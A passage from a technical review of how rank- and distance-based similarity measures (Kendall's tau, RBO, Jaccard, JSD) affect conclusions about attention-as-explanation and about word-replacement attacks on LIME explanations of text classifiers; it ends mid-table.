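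The lists in change B share no features at depth 1, half at depth 2, two thirds at depth 3 and so on, until they match at depth 6. Their RBO distance is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + 0.656/5), or 0.20. The lists in change A differ only at depths 6 to 9, where the weights are lower and the overlap is at least 5/7.

A scores higher than B under RBO for any value of p. Before weighting, A's losses of overlap add up to 0.81 across all depths, while B loses 1 at depth 1 alone, where the weight is largest.

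Top-k Jaccard is less dependable, because raising the cut-off from five to six reverses its order of A and B. The feature that B demotes is still just inside the top six, and so is one of the features that A moves. A researcher who reports Jaccard at a single k should check whether the result holds at neighboring values.

### Ties and near-zero scores

Many attributions contain ties. LIME can limit an explanation to a few words, for example, which leaves all the others without a score. Suppose two explanations of twenty features each give zero to the same fifteen, and the second reverses the order of the other five. Tau can then take three quite different values:

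- 0.89, if the program breaks ties by the order of the columns. All 105 tied pairs then count as agreements.
- 0.34, if the program breaks ties at random and averages the results. This version is called tau-a.
- 0.76, if the program adjusts the denominator for the information lost to ties. This version is called tau-b.

In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) developed versions of rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists with ties. They recommend averaging over random orders of the tied items when one list is a reference for judging the other, and adjusting for the information lost to ties when neither list is. By that rule, the adjusted version suits a comparison of two runs of the same explanation method.

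They also found that breaking ties by document number instead of at random changed RBO by more than ordinary rounding would in 10% of comparisons between search results and 66% of comparisons between artificial rankings. It inflated the scores for the same reason that column order does in the example above.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii assume that the program breaks ties arbitrarily. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* rejects this assumption for data in which large sets of items share the same score, as they often do in explanations.

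Scores that are nearly zero cause a related problem. If small random errors replace the fifteen zeros in the example, the ties disappear and those fifteen features fall in a random order. Tau then averages only 0.45, even if the top five features stay in place. Rounding the scores before ranking restores the ties, and tau-b rises to 1. The researcher still has to decide how coarsely to round, preferably based on how much the scores vary between runs on the same input.

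### Features that appear in only one list

Tau, rho and the footrule require both lists to contain the same features. This requirement fails when a researcher replaces a word in a text or compares only the top k features of each explanation. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) introduced several distances for lists whose features differ. Some are metrics, and the others satisfy a relaxed version of the triangle inequality.

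Their version of Kendall's distance assumes that a feature missing from a top-k list ranks below everything in it. It then goes through all the pairs of features that appear in either list:

- If both lists contain both features, the pair adds 1 when the order differs.
- If one list contains both features and the other contains only one, the pair adds 1 when the missing feature ranked higher in the first list.
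- If each list contains a different one of the two features, the pair adds 1, since the lists must disagree about the order.
- If one list contains both features and the other contains neither, the order in the second list is unknown, and the pair adds a fixed penalty.

A penalty of zero treats the lists as agreeing when the order of a pair is unknown, while one half is the average penalty if the unknown order is random. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes a similar penalty for pairs that are tied in one ranking but not in the other.

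For the top six words of the heartburn message before and after the replacements, this distance is 12 out of a possible 36 with a penalty of zero and 15 out of 51 with a penalty of one half, about a third of the maximum in both cases. The position-matching measure that Burger, Walter and Le called Kendall's tau gave a similarity of only 10% for the same message.

In the ten-feature example, comparing only the top five gives a distance of 0 for change A and 5 for change B. The full Kendall distances are 10 and 5, so shortening the lists is enough to change which one is larger. With the top six, the distances are 1 and 5. B is still the larger change, unlike under Jaccard, because this measure also counts the order within the top k.

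RBO needs no special rule for a feature that appears in only one list, because that feature never adds to the overlap. However, RBO also depends on the unseen features below the point where the lists end. If two lists have the same first five features in the same order and nothing else is known, RBO with p at 0.9 could range from 0.67, if the unseen features are all different, to 1. With p at 0.5, the minimum is 0.99.

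Webber and colleagues therefore defined a lower bound, an upper bound and an extrapolated score, which is calculated by assuming that the agreement seen so far continues. Corsi and Urbano note that researchers typically report the extrapolated score, which would be 1 here at any p. Reporting the bounds as well would show how much the score depends on that assumption.

The extrapolated score requires another assumption when the lists differ in length. This can happen when a replacement word already occurs elsewhere in the text, which leaves the new explanation with one word fewer. Past the end of the shorter list, the score assumes that the missing features would match at the same rate as those already seen.

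Rank-biased alignment, a newer alternative to RBO, is also top-weighted and accepts such lists. It gives each shared item a weight that depends on the average of its two positions, so an item adds to the score once instead of at every depth. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for both measures.

### The simulation behind one choice of RBO

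Burger, Chen and Le needed a similarity measure to guide a program that replaces words in a text until LIME's explanation changes. It had to emphasize the top of a list, reflect feature weights, and accept lists with different members and different lengths. They concluded that only RBO met all four requirements.

To support their choice of rank-biased overlap (RBO), the researchers shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times and compared each result with the original, focusing on the top five. Jaccard, Kendall and Spearman similarity, restricted to the top five, were zero for more than half of the shuffles and otherwise changed in steps. RBO varied more smoothly because features outside the top five still affected it slightly.

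The Jaccard result is predictable from counting. A random shuffle has a 58% chance of putting none of the original top five features back in the top five, and the index can take only six values, one for each possible number of shared features.

The simulation is good evidence that RBO suits their program, which changes one word at a time and must check whether each replacement helped. A measure that stays at zero can't show this. The simulation is weaker evidence that RBO is the best measure for reporting stability, because real explanations rarely change like a random shuffle, and zero is a reasonable score for two explanations with no top features in common. The comparison also calculated RBO from all 50 positions but the other measures from only five.

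RBO also meets the requirement about feature weights only loosely, because its weights come from p and the feature's position rather than from LIME's scores. Burger, Chen and Le describe position as a coarse form of weighting and prefer it because they did not know how large a difference in scores would be meaningful. They set p to 0.75 for film reviews, 0.49 for symptom descriptions and 0.32 for very short texts, which puts at least 90% of the weight on the top five, three and two features respectively.

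### When cosine similarity can stand in for Kendall's tau

Tau is hard to use for training a model to have stable explanations because it changes only when two features swap places, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, proposed training with cosine similarity instead and proved that the two measures agree on average under certain conditions.

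Their theorem compares two attributions, X and X′, with a third, Y. The scores in X and X′ must be non-negative, and those in Y must be random and positive. It must also be possible to turn X into X′ step by step, by swapping two scores or shrinking one, without ever increasing the cosine similarity to Y. Under these conditions, the expected tau between X and Y is at least as high as that between X′ and Y.

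Swapping two scores in X lowers its cosine similarity to Y only if X and Y had ranked those two features in the same order. A swap that lowers the similarity therefore makes that pair discordant, which lowers tau. The swap can also affect pairs that include a feature ranked between the two, but on average those changes do not raise tau.

For shrinking, the proof considers the case where the highest score falls just below the second highest. If this lowers the cosine similarity, the feature that originally ranked first probably has the higher score in Y too, so the new order is probably wrong. This step assumes that the two features were equally likely beforehand to have the higher score in Y, which is true if all the scores come from the same distribution. The pixels of a real heatmap may not meet that condition.

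Wang and Kong assume that a suitable series of steps exists. In simulations with up to ten features, they found one at least 80% of the time. They also compared a fixed list of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random lists and found that tau and cosine similarity rose together.

The theorem is about averages, so the two measures can still disagree about a particular explanation. They do so when the six scores of the original heartburn explanation are reordered. Reversing the order of the last five scores leaves cosine similarity at 0.94 but lowers tau to −0.33. Swapping only the top two scores lowers cosine similarity to 0.63 but leaves tau at 0.87. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the high score of "heartburn", while tau gives that score no special weight.

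## Attention weights as explanations

In 2019, two papers with opposing titles started a debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the evidence came from three measures: Kendall's tau between rankings of words, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between sets of attention weights, and total variation distance (TVD) between outputs.

Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks, a common design for language models before transformers. An encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention gives each hidden state a weight, the model multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. If the model calls a film review negative and "waste" has most of the weight, a reader will probably conclude that "waste" was the reason.

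Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights can be treated as an explanation of a prediction only if they rank words much as other importance scores do, and if very different weights would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace reported that neither condition held consistently.

### Agreement with other importance scores

For each text, they calculated tau between the attention weights and two other scores. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out importance, the TVD between the outputs with and without the word. They also tested a simple averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain no information about neighboring words. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset.

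| Dataset | Average length in words | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

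The low tau values for the recurrent encoder may come from the low-ranked words, since most pairs of words in a long text contain no important word. For a review of 179 words, tau would be 0.37 if both rankings had the same 37 words at the top, in the same order, and the rest in random order. Tau would also be 0.37 if the top ten words of one ranking were scattered at random through the other and the remaining words had a tau of 0.42. Someone who looks only at the highlighted words would see perfect agreement in the first case and almost none in the second.

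The same calculation shows that perfect agreement on the top five to eight words for 20 Newsgroups, or the top four for SST, with random order below them, would be enough to produce the reported values.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower tau, but gave two reasons to doubt that this explained their results. One was that such noise should also lower the tau between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average over 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out scores. This is weak evidence about the most important words, because a difference in tau between long rankings mostly reflects how they order the unimportant words. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure a word's effect on the output, so their higher tau may only mean that they agree better about the unimportant words.

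The other reason was that tau was much higher with the averaging encoder, although the texts contained just as many irrelevant words. But some of that agreement comes from the averaging model's structure. With the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by another factor for that word. A word with almost no attention therefore tends to have almost no gradient, so the two rankings also agree near the bottom.

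In a recurrent encoder, a word can affect the output through its neighbors' hidden states, even if its own hidden state gets little attention weight. The low tau may therefore reflect a real property of these models. It shows that attention and gradients rank the words of a text differently overall, but it doesn't prove that they disagree about the most important words. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the two rankings agree on the top k words.

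### Low agreement among the other methods

Low agreement with other methods counts against attention only if those methods are a suitable standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, two SHAP approximations and two gradient-based methods with attention and with one another, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. With a recurrent network, the other methods had an average tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, they agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17).

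On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. A researcher who rejected attention for its low tau would have to reject the other methods too. The order reversed because the model changed, while the measure stayed the same.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, gave an example where tau revealed little about what readers see. Most of the heatmaps for one film-review sentence highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between methods was 0.01. They recommended that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and pointed out that several different rankings of the words could be equally faithful.

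Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, instead recommended Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. In their invented example, two explanations of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" give "great" scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43 and Pearson correlation is 0.99. The example also shows the weakness of Pearson correlation, since one high score that both explanations share can hide differences in all the other scores.

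On real data, Pearson correlation was higher than tau in nearly every comparison. For film reviews, the average agreement between methods was 0.72 with Pearson and 0.47 with tau on the recurrent network, and 0.36 and 0.18 on DistilBERT. Much of that gap is a difference of scale. If the scores were normally distributed, Pearson correlations of 0.72 and 0.36 would correspond to tau values of 0.51 and 0.23. This may be why Neely and colleagues reported that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave results similar to tau's.

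The choice between tau and Pearson correlation can still determine whether a change in training appears to increase or reduce agreement between explanation methods. Jukić and colleagues also trained the recurrent network with a penalty that discourages its hidden states from becoming too similar. On film reviews, the penalty raised tau from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered Pearson correlation from 0.72 to 0.64. On sentences labeled as subjective or objective, it lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.48 but raised Pearson correlation from 0.66 to 0.70. These are small differences between averages of five runs, and attention was not one of the methods compared.

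### Replacing the attention weights

To test whether different attention weights would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) between the original and new outputs. For one negative film review, the median was 0.006. Many texts had similarly small changes, even when a single word had received most of the attention.

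Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, also shuffled the weights but measured the effect on F1, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many predicted labels are correct. Shuffling lowered F1 by 3.9 points on AG News (news articles), 5.0 on SST, 13.4 on IMDB and 14.1 on 20 Newsgroups. On Diabetes, F1 fell to zero. The networks differed slightly from the originals. The F1 and median TVD results are compatible, because a shuffle can leave most outputs almost unchanged and still reverse a sizable minority of labels. But the claim that shuffling hardly matters is much weaker under F1 than under median TVD.

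For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights with the highest JSD from the original weights, while keeping the output almost the same. They allowed the output to change by a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. Hospital records that the model labeled as diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are reliable signs of it.

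A JSD of 0.65 means that the weights have changed drastically, and using TVD would lead to the same conclusion. JSD is at most ln 2 × TVD, so the TVD between the two sets of weights must be at least 0.94. At most 6% of the total weight can then stay where it was, so a word that had 50% of the attention keeps no more than 6%.

A change in attention weights matters less if the original weights were spread out. If 179 words have equal weights, moving all the weight to any one of them gives a JSD of 0.68, even though no word originally stood out as important. The cases that count against attention as an explanation are therefore those where one word originally had a high weight. Jain and Wallace also found many such cases, since the highest JSD fell only slightly as attention became more concentrated.

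JSD also doesn't measure whether the new weights are a reasonable explanation, since it is the same whether the weight of "waste" moves to "was" or to another word that criticizes the film. Tutek and Šnajder concluded that a researcher who doesn't know which explanations are plausible can't tell from a high JSD whether the search found a misleading explanation or a valid alternative.

### How much the output may change

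In a task with two classes, a TVD limit of 0.01 lets the probability of each class change by up to 0.01. A probability of 0.50 can move only as far as 0.49 or 0.51, but a probability of 0.01 can double or fall to zero. KL divergence, measured from the original output to the new one, is about fifteen times as large for a change from 0.01 to 0.02 as for one from 0.50 to 0.51 (0.0031 versus 0.0002). A limit based on KL would therefore be stricter for confident predictions, such as the one for the film review in Jain and Wallace's main example, which had a 0.01 probability of being positive.

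The encoder also affects how easily the weights can change without changing the output. Tutek and Šnajder showed that the model's score, before it is converted to a probability, is the weighted average of the scores each hidden state would get alone. If every hidden state leads to nearly the same prediction, almost any weights will produce nearly the same output. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89.

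Training the network to keep each hidden state close to the representation of its own word lowered the average probability to 0.62. Shuffling the weights then reduced F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, although the training itself reduced F1 by only about one point. The original result therefore depends partly on how these encoders spread information across a text, and a change in training can alter it even when the measure stays the same.

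### Adversaries trained as whole models

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the low correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights because it treated every text separately and bypassed the part of the model that calculates attention. They argued that the search's success was unsurprising, since it had 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to match.

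"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed learned attention weights. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but by less than 0.01 on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, so the paper excluded those two datasets. The small change in F1 also makes the very low Kendall's tau on 20 Newsgroups less informative, because the model hardly needs its learned weights there.

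They also retrained the model with eight random seeds to get a baseline JSD, which shows how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. Attention changed little between seeds on SST, so a high JSD there is unusual. It varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the high JSDs from the original search are less notable for that group.

Finally, they trained new models to match the original outputs while using different attention. Training minimized TVD(outputs) − λ × KL(new attention, original attention), where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Their results for every λ make it possible to see how the permitted output change affects the conclusion:

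| Dataset | Average TVD with λ = 0 | Highest JSD with average TVD up to 0.02 | Highest JSD with average TVD up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| SST | 0.032 | No model qualifies | 0.65 |

With the average TVD limited to 0.01, only Anemia has any qualifying models, and their highest JSD is 0.19. With a limit of 0.05, JSD reaches its maximum on IMDB and comes close on SST. Changing the limit alone can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether a model can make the same predictions with very different attention.

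A limit of 0.01 is too strict for whole models, however, since TVD exceeds it on three of the four datasets even when λ is zero and the model is trained only to match the outputs. The increase in TVD from changing the attention is more informative. On IMDB, reaching a JSD of 0.41 raised TVD only from 0.011 to 0.014. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but said that the search on individual texts had considerably exaggerated how easy it is.

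On Diabetes, one of these models had a JSD of 0.65 and an average TVD of only 0.051, but its F1 was 0.690, lower than with equal weights for every word. Only about a fifth of the test patients have diabetes, so the average TVD can be small even when the model makes many errors on those patients, whose cases matter most for F1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested attention weights without using a distance between explanations. They trained a simple network that sees each word without context, and fixed its weights for attention in advance. The table shows the network's F1 score with each set of weights.

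| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDB, the adversarial weights performed worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that the original weights contain information about the words that is missing from the adversarial weights, although it doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Anemia is an exception, perhaps because its adversarial weights were closer to the original ones.

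### Re-tests with other rank measures

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) used a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to positions with high attention. The average was 0.92 for the kind of recurrent network and attention that Jain and Wallace had mainly tested. This figure and the earlier 0.37 come from different comparisons, so the higher value does not by itself reverse the earlier finding.

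Wen and colleagues ranked the hidden states in each text by attention and grouped those with the same rank across all texts. They then estimated the mutual information between each group and the outputs, which measures how much information the hidden states contain about the predictions. Each dataset therefore has one correlation, which is based only on the highest ranks and concerns hidden states instead of input words. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) also notes that weighted rank correlations generally lack a symmetry that unweighted ones have, which is another reason not to compare 0.92 and 0.37 directly.

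Training adversarial models like Wiegreffe and Pinter's lowered the weighted tau by at most 0.09. On AG News it fell by only 0.05, although the JSD between the adversarial and original attention was 0.66. These results are compatible because the adversarial model may attend to different words whose hidden states are also informative. The explanation has changed almost completely as measured by JSD, but attention still identifies informative hidden states as measured by the weighted tau.

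*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that attention correlated more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with that of input words. For sparse attention, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero, the correlation with word importance fell as sparsity increased.

The measure may explain part of that fall in correlation. Meister and colleagues used tau-b, which adjusts for ties. If attention is zero for all but ten of 179 words and the importance scores have no ties, tau-b can't exceed 0.33, even if those ten words are the most important and attention ranks them in the right order. The finding that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to important words is therefore weaker than the fall suggests.

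### Comparisons that are still missing

No study appears to have recalculated Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and word importance with RBO or top-k overlap, so it is unknown whether their main finding about rankings would reverse if only the most important words counted. No study appears to have repeated their search for alternative weights with a KL limit on the output, either. They released their code, so both tests would be fairly easy to run.

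*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers must change a model's parts to establish what it uses, because correlations can't show cause. It cites a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues in which the attention heads (the separate attention units in a transformer) with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

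*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the role of attention as still contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly tested classifiers. It instead tests models that generate text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. It first confirms that an intervention has redistributed 16–24% of the attention, then tests whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction.

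## Word replacements that change text explanations

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights without changing the text. An attacker targeting LIME instead replaces a few words with near-synonyms, trying to change the explanation but not the model's predicted class. Reported success rates for one such attack range from 0% to 100% on the same dataset, depending on the similarity measure.

Burger, Chen and Le designed the attack, and Burger, Walter and Le added a similarity threshold at which it stops. The program works as follows:

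1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's predicted probability changes. It sorts the words by that change, leaving out very common words and the words that LIME ranks highest.
2. For each word on the list, it finds possible replacements with the same part of speech and a similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents how a word is used).
3. It rejects replacements that change the predicted class.
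4. It runs LIME on each remaining version of the text and compares the new explanation with the original.
5. It keeps the replacement that lowers the similarity most, then moves on to the next word.
6. It stops with a success when the similarity reaches the threshold. It stops with a failure when it runs out of words or reaches a limit on replacements.

The program uses the similarity measure both to guide its search for word replacements and to determine whether the search succeeded. With a different measure, it chooses different replacements, so the success rates for two measures come from different sets of altered texts.

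The third step is also loose. In a two-class task, the model's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the predicted class. LIME explains the probability, so a very different explanation might then be correct. The attention experiments limited output changes much more strictly.

### One replaced word under seven measures

One text that Burger, Walter and Le attacked is a tweet by someone who loves dogs but wishes one would help more during tennis. The program's only change was to replace "play" with "toy".

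| Position | Original text | Weight | Altered text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | 2.60 | tennis | 3.04 |
| 2 | balls | 2.10 | dogs | 2.68 |
| 3 | helpful | 0.44 | balls | 2.22 |
| 4 | fetching | 0.39 | love | 0.47 |
| 5 | love | 0.29 | fetching | 0.42 |
| 6 | play | 0.07 | toy | 0.39 |
| 7 | tennis | 0.04 | helpful | 0.39 |
| 8 | wish | 0.03 | wish | 0.09 |

The published similarity is 28.9%, under RBO with p at 0.5. The other values below follow from the two lists.

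| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Share of positions with the same word (the paper's "Kendall") | 13% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 29% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 45% |
| Share of word pairs in the same order, treating "toy" as "play" | 64% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 69% |
| Jaccard | 78% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 99% |

At all four of the paper's thresholds, from 30% to 60%, the attack succeeds under the first two measures in the table and fails under the last four. Those failures are hard to defend, because "tennis" went from almost no weight to the highest weight. But the replacement is also questionable, since nobody would write that they "toy tennis", and a model may reasonably treat a garbled sentence differently.

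### Success rates for nine measures

In their 2024 experiments, Burger, Walter and Le explained DistilBERT's predictions on two datasets: tweets labeled for gender bias, averaging 11 words, and symptom descriptions, averaging 29. They ran 50 attacks for each combination of measure and threshold, or 1,800 per dataset. They left out film reviews because those would have taken about 125 days of computing.

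| Measure | Tweets, 30% | Tweets, 50% | Tweets, 60% | Symptoms, 30% | Symptoms, 50% | Symptoms, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted "Kendall" | 52% | 74% | 81% | 42% | 72% | 84% |
| Jaccard | 2% | 88% | 100% | 6% | 98% | 100% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Footrule | 14% | 83% | 100% | 18% | 92% | 100% |
| Weighted footrule | 2% | 43% | 69% | 4% | 60% | 94% |
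| RBO, p = 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 40% | 6% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0% | 29% | 40% | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Burger, Walter and Le concluded that the Kendall measure is too sensitive to be useful, that weighted Jaccard and RBO with p at 0.9 are coarse, and that RBO in general is a good compromise. They also concluded, more broadly, that a poor choice of measure can badly distort an estimate of stability. The table strongly supports this broader conclusion. It is weaker evidence about which measures are too sensitive, because the measures rank differently at different thresholds. On the tweets, at a threshold of 30%, more attacks succeed under the footrule than under Jaccard, but at 50% fewer do.

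Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. With 50 texts, a success rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The percentages for the tweets are more consistent with a sample of 42 than 50, so the results probably don't include all 50 tweets.

### What it takes to reach 50%

The Jaccard index barely tests LIME. In the tweet about dogs, LIME scored every word except the very common ones. When it does that, the set of words in the explanation depends only on the text, so the scores don't affect the index. Replacing a third of the words then lowers the similarity to 50%, even if the explanation method is perfectly stable.

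The number of replacements fits this account. On the symptom texts at the 50% threshold, successful attacks replaced 17% of the words (about five per text) under Jaccard and 5% (one or two per text) under RBO with p = 0.5.

Weighted Jaccard has the opposite problem. "Dogs" and "balls" account for 79% of the original weight in the tweet, so the score can't fall below 79% while both words stay in the text. The 2023 version of the attack protected the top two words of each tweet. If the 2024 version did the same, no attack on this tweet could have succeeded under weighted Jaccard, however much LIME's ranking changed.

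RBO with p at 0.5 puts half its weight on the first position. If the top word keeps its place, the lists share at least one word at every depth, and the similarity is at least ½ + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ⅓ + …, which adds up to ln 2, or 69%. If another word takes first place, the similarity is at most 50%. Because no value between 50% and 69% is possible, the 50% and 60% thresholds both test whether the top word loses first place, so the success rates in those columns are identical.

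With p at 0.9, the weight is spread so widely that reversing an eight-word explanation would still leave it 59% similar to the original. To lower the similarity to 50%, the attack would have to replace words in the explanation as well as reorder them. The low success rates for this measure on short tweets are therefore weak evidence of how stable the top of the explanation is.

The papers disagree about which values of p put more weight on the top features. Burger, Walter and Le correctly state that values near 0 do, since RBO's definition gives the first depth a weight of 1 − p. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, state that values near 1 do. Their success rates for p = 0.5 are identical at the 50% and 60% thresholds, so the mistake appears to be in the description and not in the calculations.

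### The formula printed as Kendall's tau

Burger, Walter and Le describe their Kendall measure as a count of word pairs in opposite order, which is the standard definition. However, the formula they print counts mismatched positions.

The two counts can differ widely. If the first of ten words moves to the end, every position changes, and the printed formula gives a similarity of zero. Only nine of the 45 pairs change order, so 80% of the pairs still agree and tau is 0.6. Smaller changes can also produce a large gap. In a list of eight words, swapping three separate pairs of neighbors leaves only two words in place, a similarity of 25%, although 89% of the pairs keep their order. LIME could easily produce such swaps between two runs on the same text if several words have nearly equal scores.

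*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) changed how the formula handles lists of different lengths. The formula still counts positions, and the paper repeats the earlier success rates and conclusion about Kendall's tau.

The published scores for the heartburn message suggest that the mistake is in the program as well as the printed formula. Without very common words, the original message has nine different words and the altered one has ten. If "heartburn" is the only word that keeps its position, the printed formula gives one in ten, which matches the published 10%. The published weighted score of 48% also matches, since "heartburn" had about 48% of the original weight.

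The near-100% success rates therefore show that exact position matching is a poor measure for LIME explanations. They are not evidence against Kendall's tau, which neither paper appears to have tested.

The 2025 paper also gives the RBO formula without the final term that raises the score for identical lists to 100%. With p at 0.9, two identical lists of eight words would then score only 57%, so at the 60% threshold every attack on a tweet with such a list would succeed before replacing a word. The reported success rate is 28%, so the program probably included the term.

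### How much LIME varies without an attack

Burger, Chen and Le measured how much LIME's explanations change when the text stays the same. They had LIME sample from 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies of the text and compared the resulting explanations with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews.

They also compared the attack with ordinary variation between runs, using measures other than the one that guided the search. This is a better design than using the same measure for both the search and the comparison. The table shows the share of DistilBERT's top-ranked words that stayed at the top. "Top" means the first two words for tweets, three for symptoms and five for film reviews.

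| Condition | Tweets | Symptoms | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| Random replacements | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Search steered by center of mass | 89% | 91% | 89% |
| Search steered by Euclidean distance | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| Search steered by RBO | 71% | 73% | 75% |

On all three datasets, the search steered by RBO changed the top words more than LIME's own variation did. This is the best evidence in these studies that the attack works. But on tweets, the search removed barely more top words than random replacements did.

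Center of mass is the point in the list around which the weights balance. The search guided by this measure often succeeded in moving the point a long way with few replacements. But the top words changed no more than they did between two ordinary runs with no replacements, so readers would have noticed no more change than usual.

The measure used to judge two searches can also change which one does better. On tweets, the search guided by Euclidean distance removed more of the top words than the search guided by RBO. But when Burger, Chen and Le judged the same attacks by how much the rank correlation of the top words fell, the RBO search did better (0.48 against 0.39).

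A baseline from single runs still understates how often the attack will appear to succeed by chance, because the attack runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps the lowest similarity. Suppose the similarity between two runs on an unchanged text falls below the threshold 2% of the time. If the attack tries 100 replacements that have no real effect, and each run of LIME draws new random samples, the chance of at least one apparent success is 87%.

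### A stronger search

The search can miss a replacement that would have worked, so a failed attack doesn't prove that an explanation is stable. The original search is greedy, meaning it takes the best replacement for one word at a time and never revisits a choice. Burger and Walter compared it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten altered versions of a text. In each of up to ten rounds, the algorithm discards the less successful half, joins the beginning of one surviving version to the end of another, and makes new random replacements. The genetic algorithm takes about three and a half times as long as the greedy search.

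The table shows success rates on the symptom texts at the 50% threshold.

| Measure | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 22% | 50% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 13% | 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 13% | 35% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 4% | 30% |
| Weighted footrule | 61% | 80% |
| Jaccard | 100% | 95% |

Success rates rose most for the measures under which LIME had looked most stable, which means that part of the gap between measures in the 2024 study came from a weak search. Burger and Walter used only about 20 texts per dataset, so the increase for RBO with p at 0.5 is from roughly five successes to ten. On the tweets, the success rate for the same measure rose only from 45% to 47%.

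The genetic algorithm sometimes also needed fewer replacements. At the 30% threshold under the weighted footrule, the easiest symptom text took seven replacements with the greedy search and three with the genetic algorithm. The number matters because replacements are often poor. In one description of a rash, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips", a word with a similar embedding that names a different part of the body. When a replacement changes the meaning of the text in this way, a change in the explanation may be appropriate.

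### Giving credit for synonyms

Under most ranking measures, an attack can lower the similarity just by replacing a word, even if LIME gives the new word the same score and position. Burger, Walter and colleagues changed the measures to give partial credit when the old and new words are similar. The credit runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how similar the two words' embeddings are. They then rescored the attacks that had succeeded under the original measures. These are the success rates at the 50% threshold:

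| Measure | Tweets, original | Tweets, with credit | Symptoms, original | Symptoms, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
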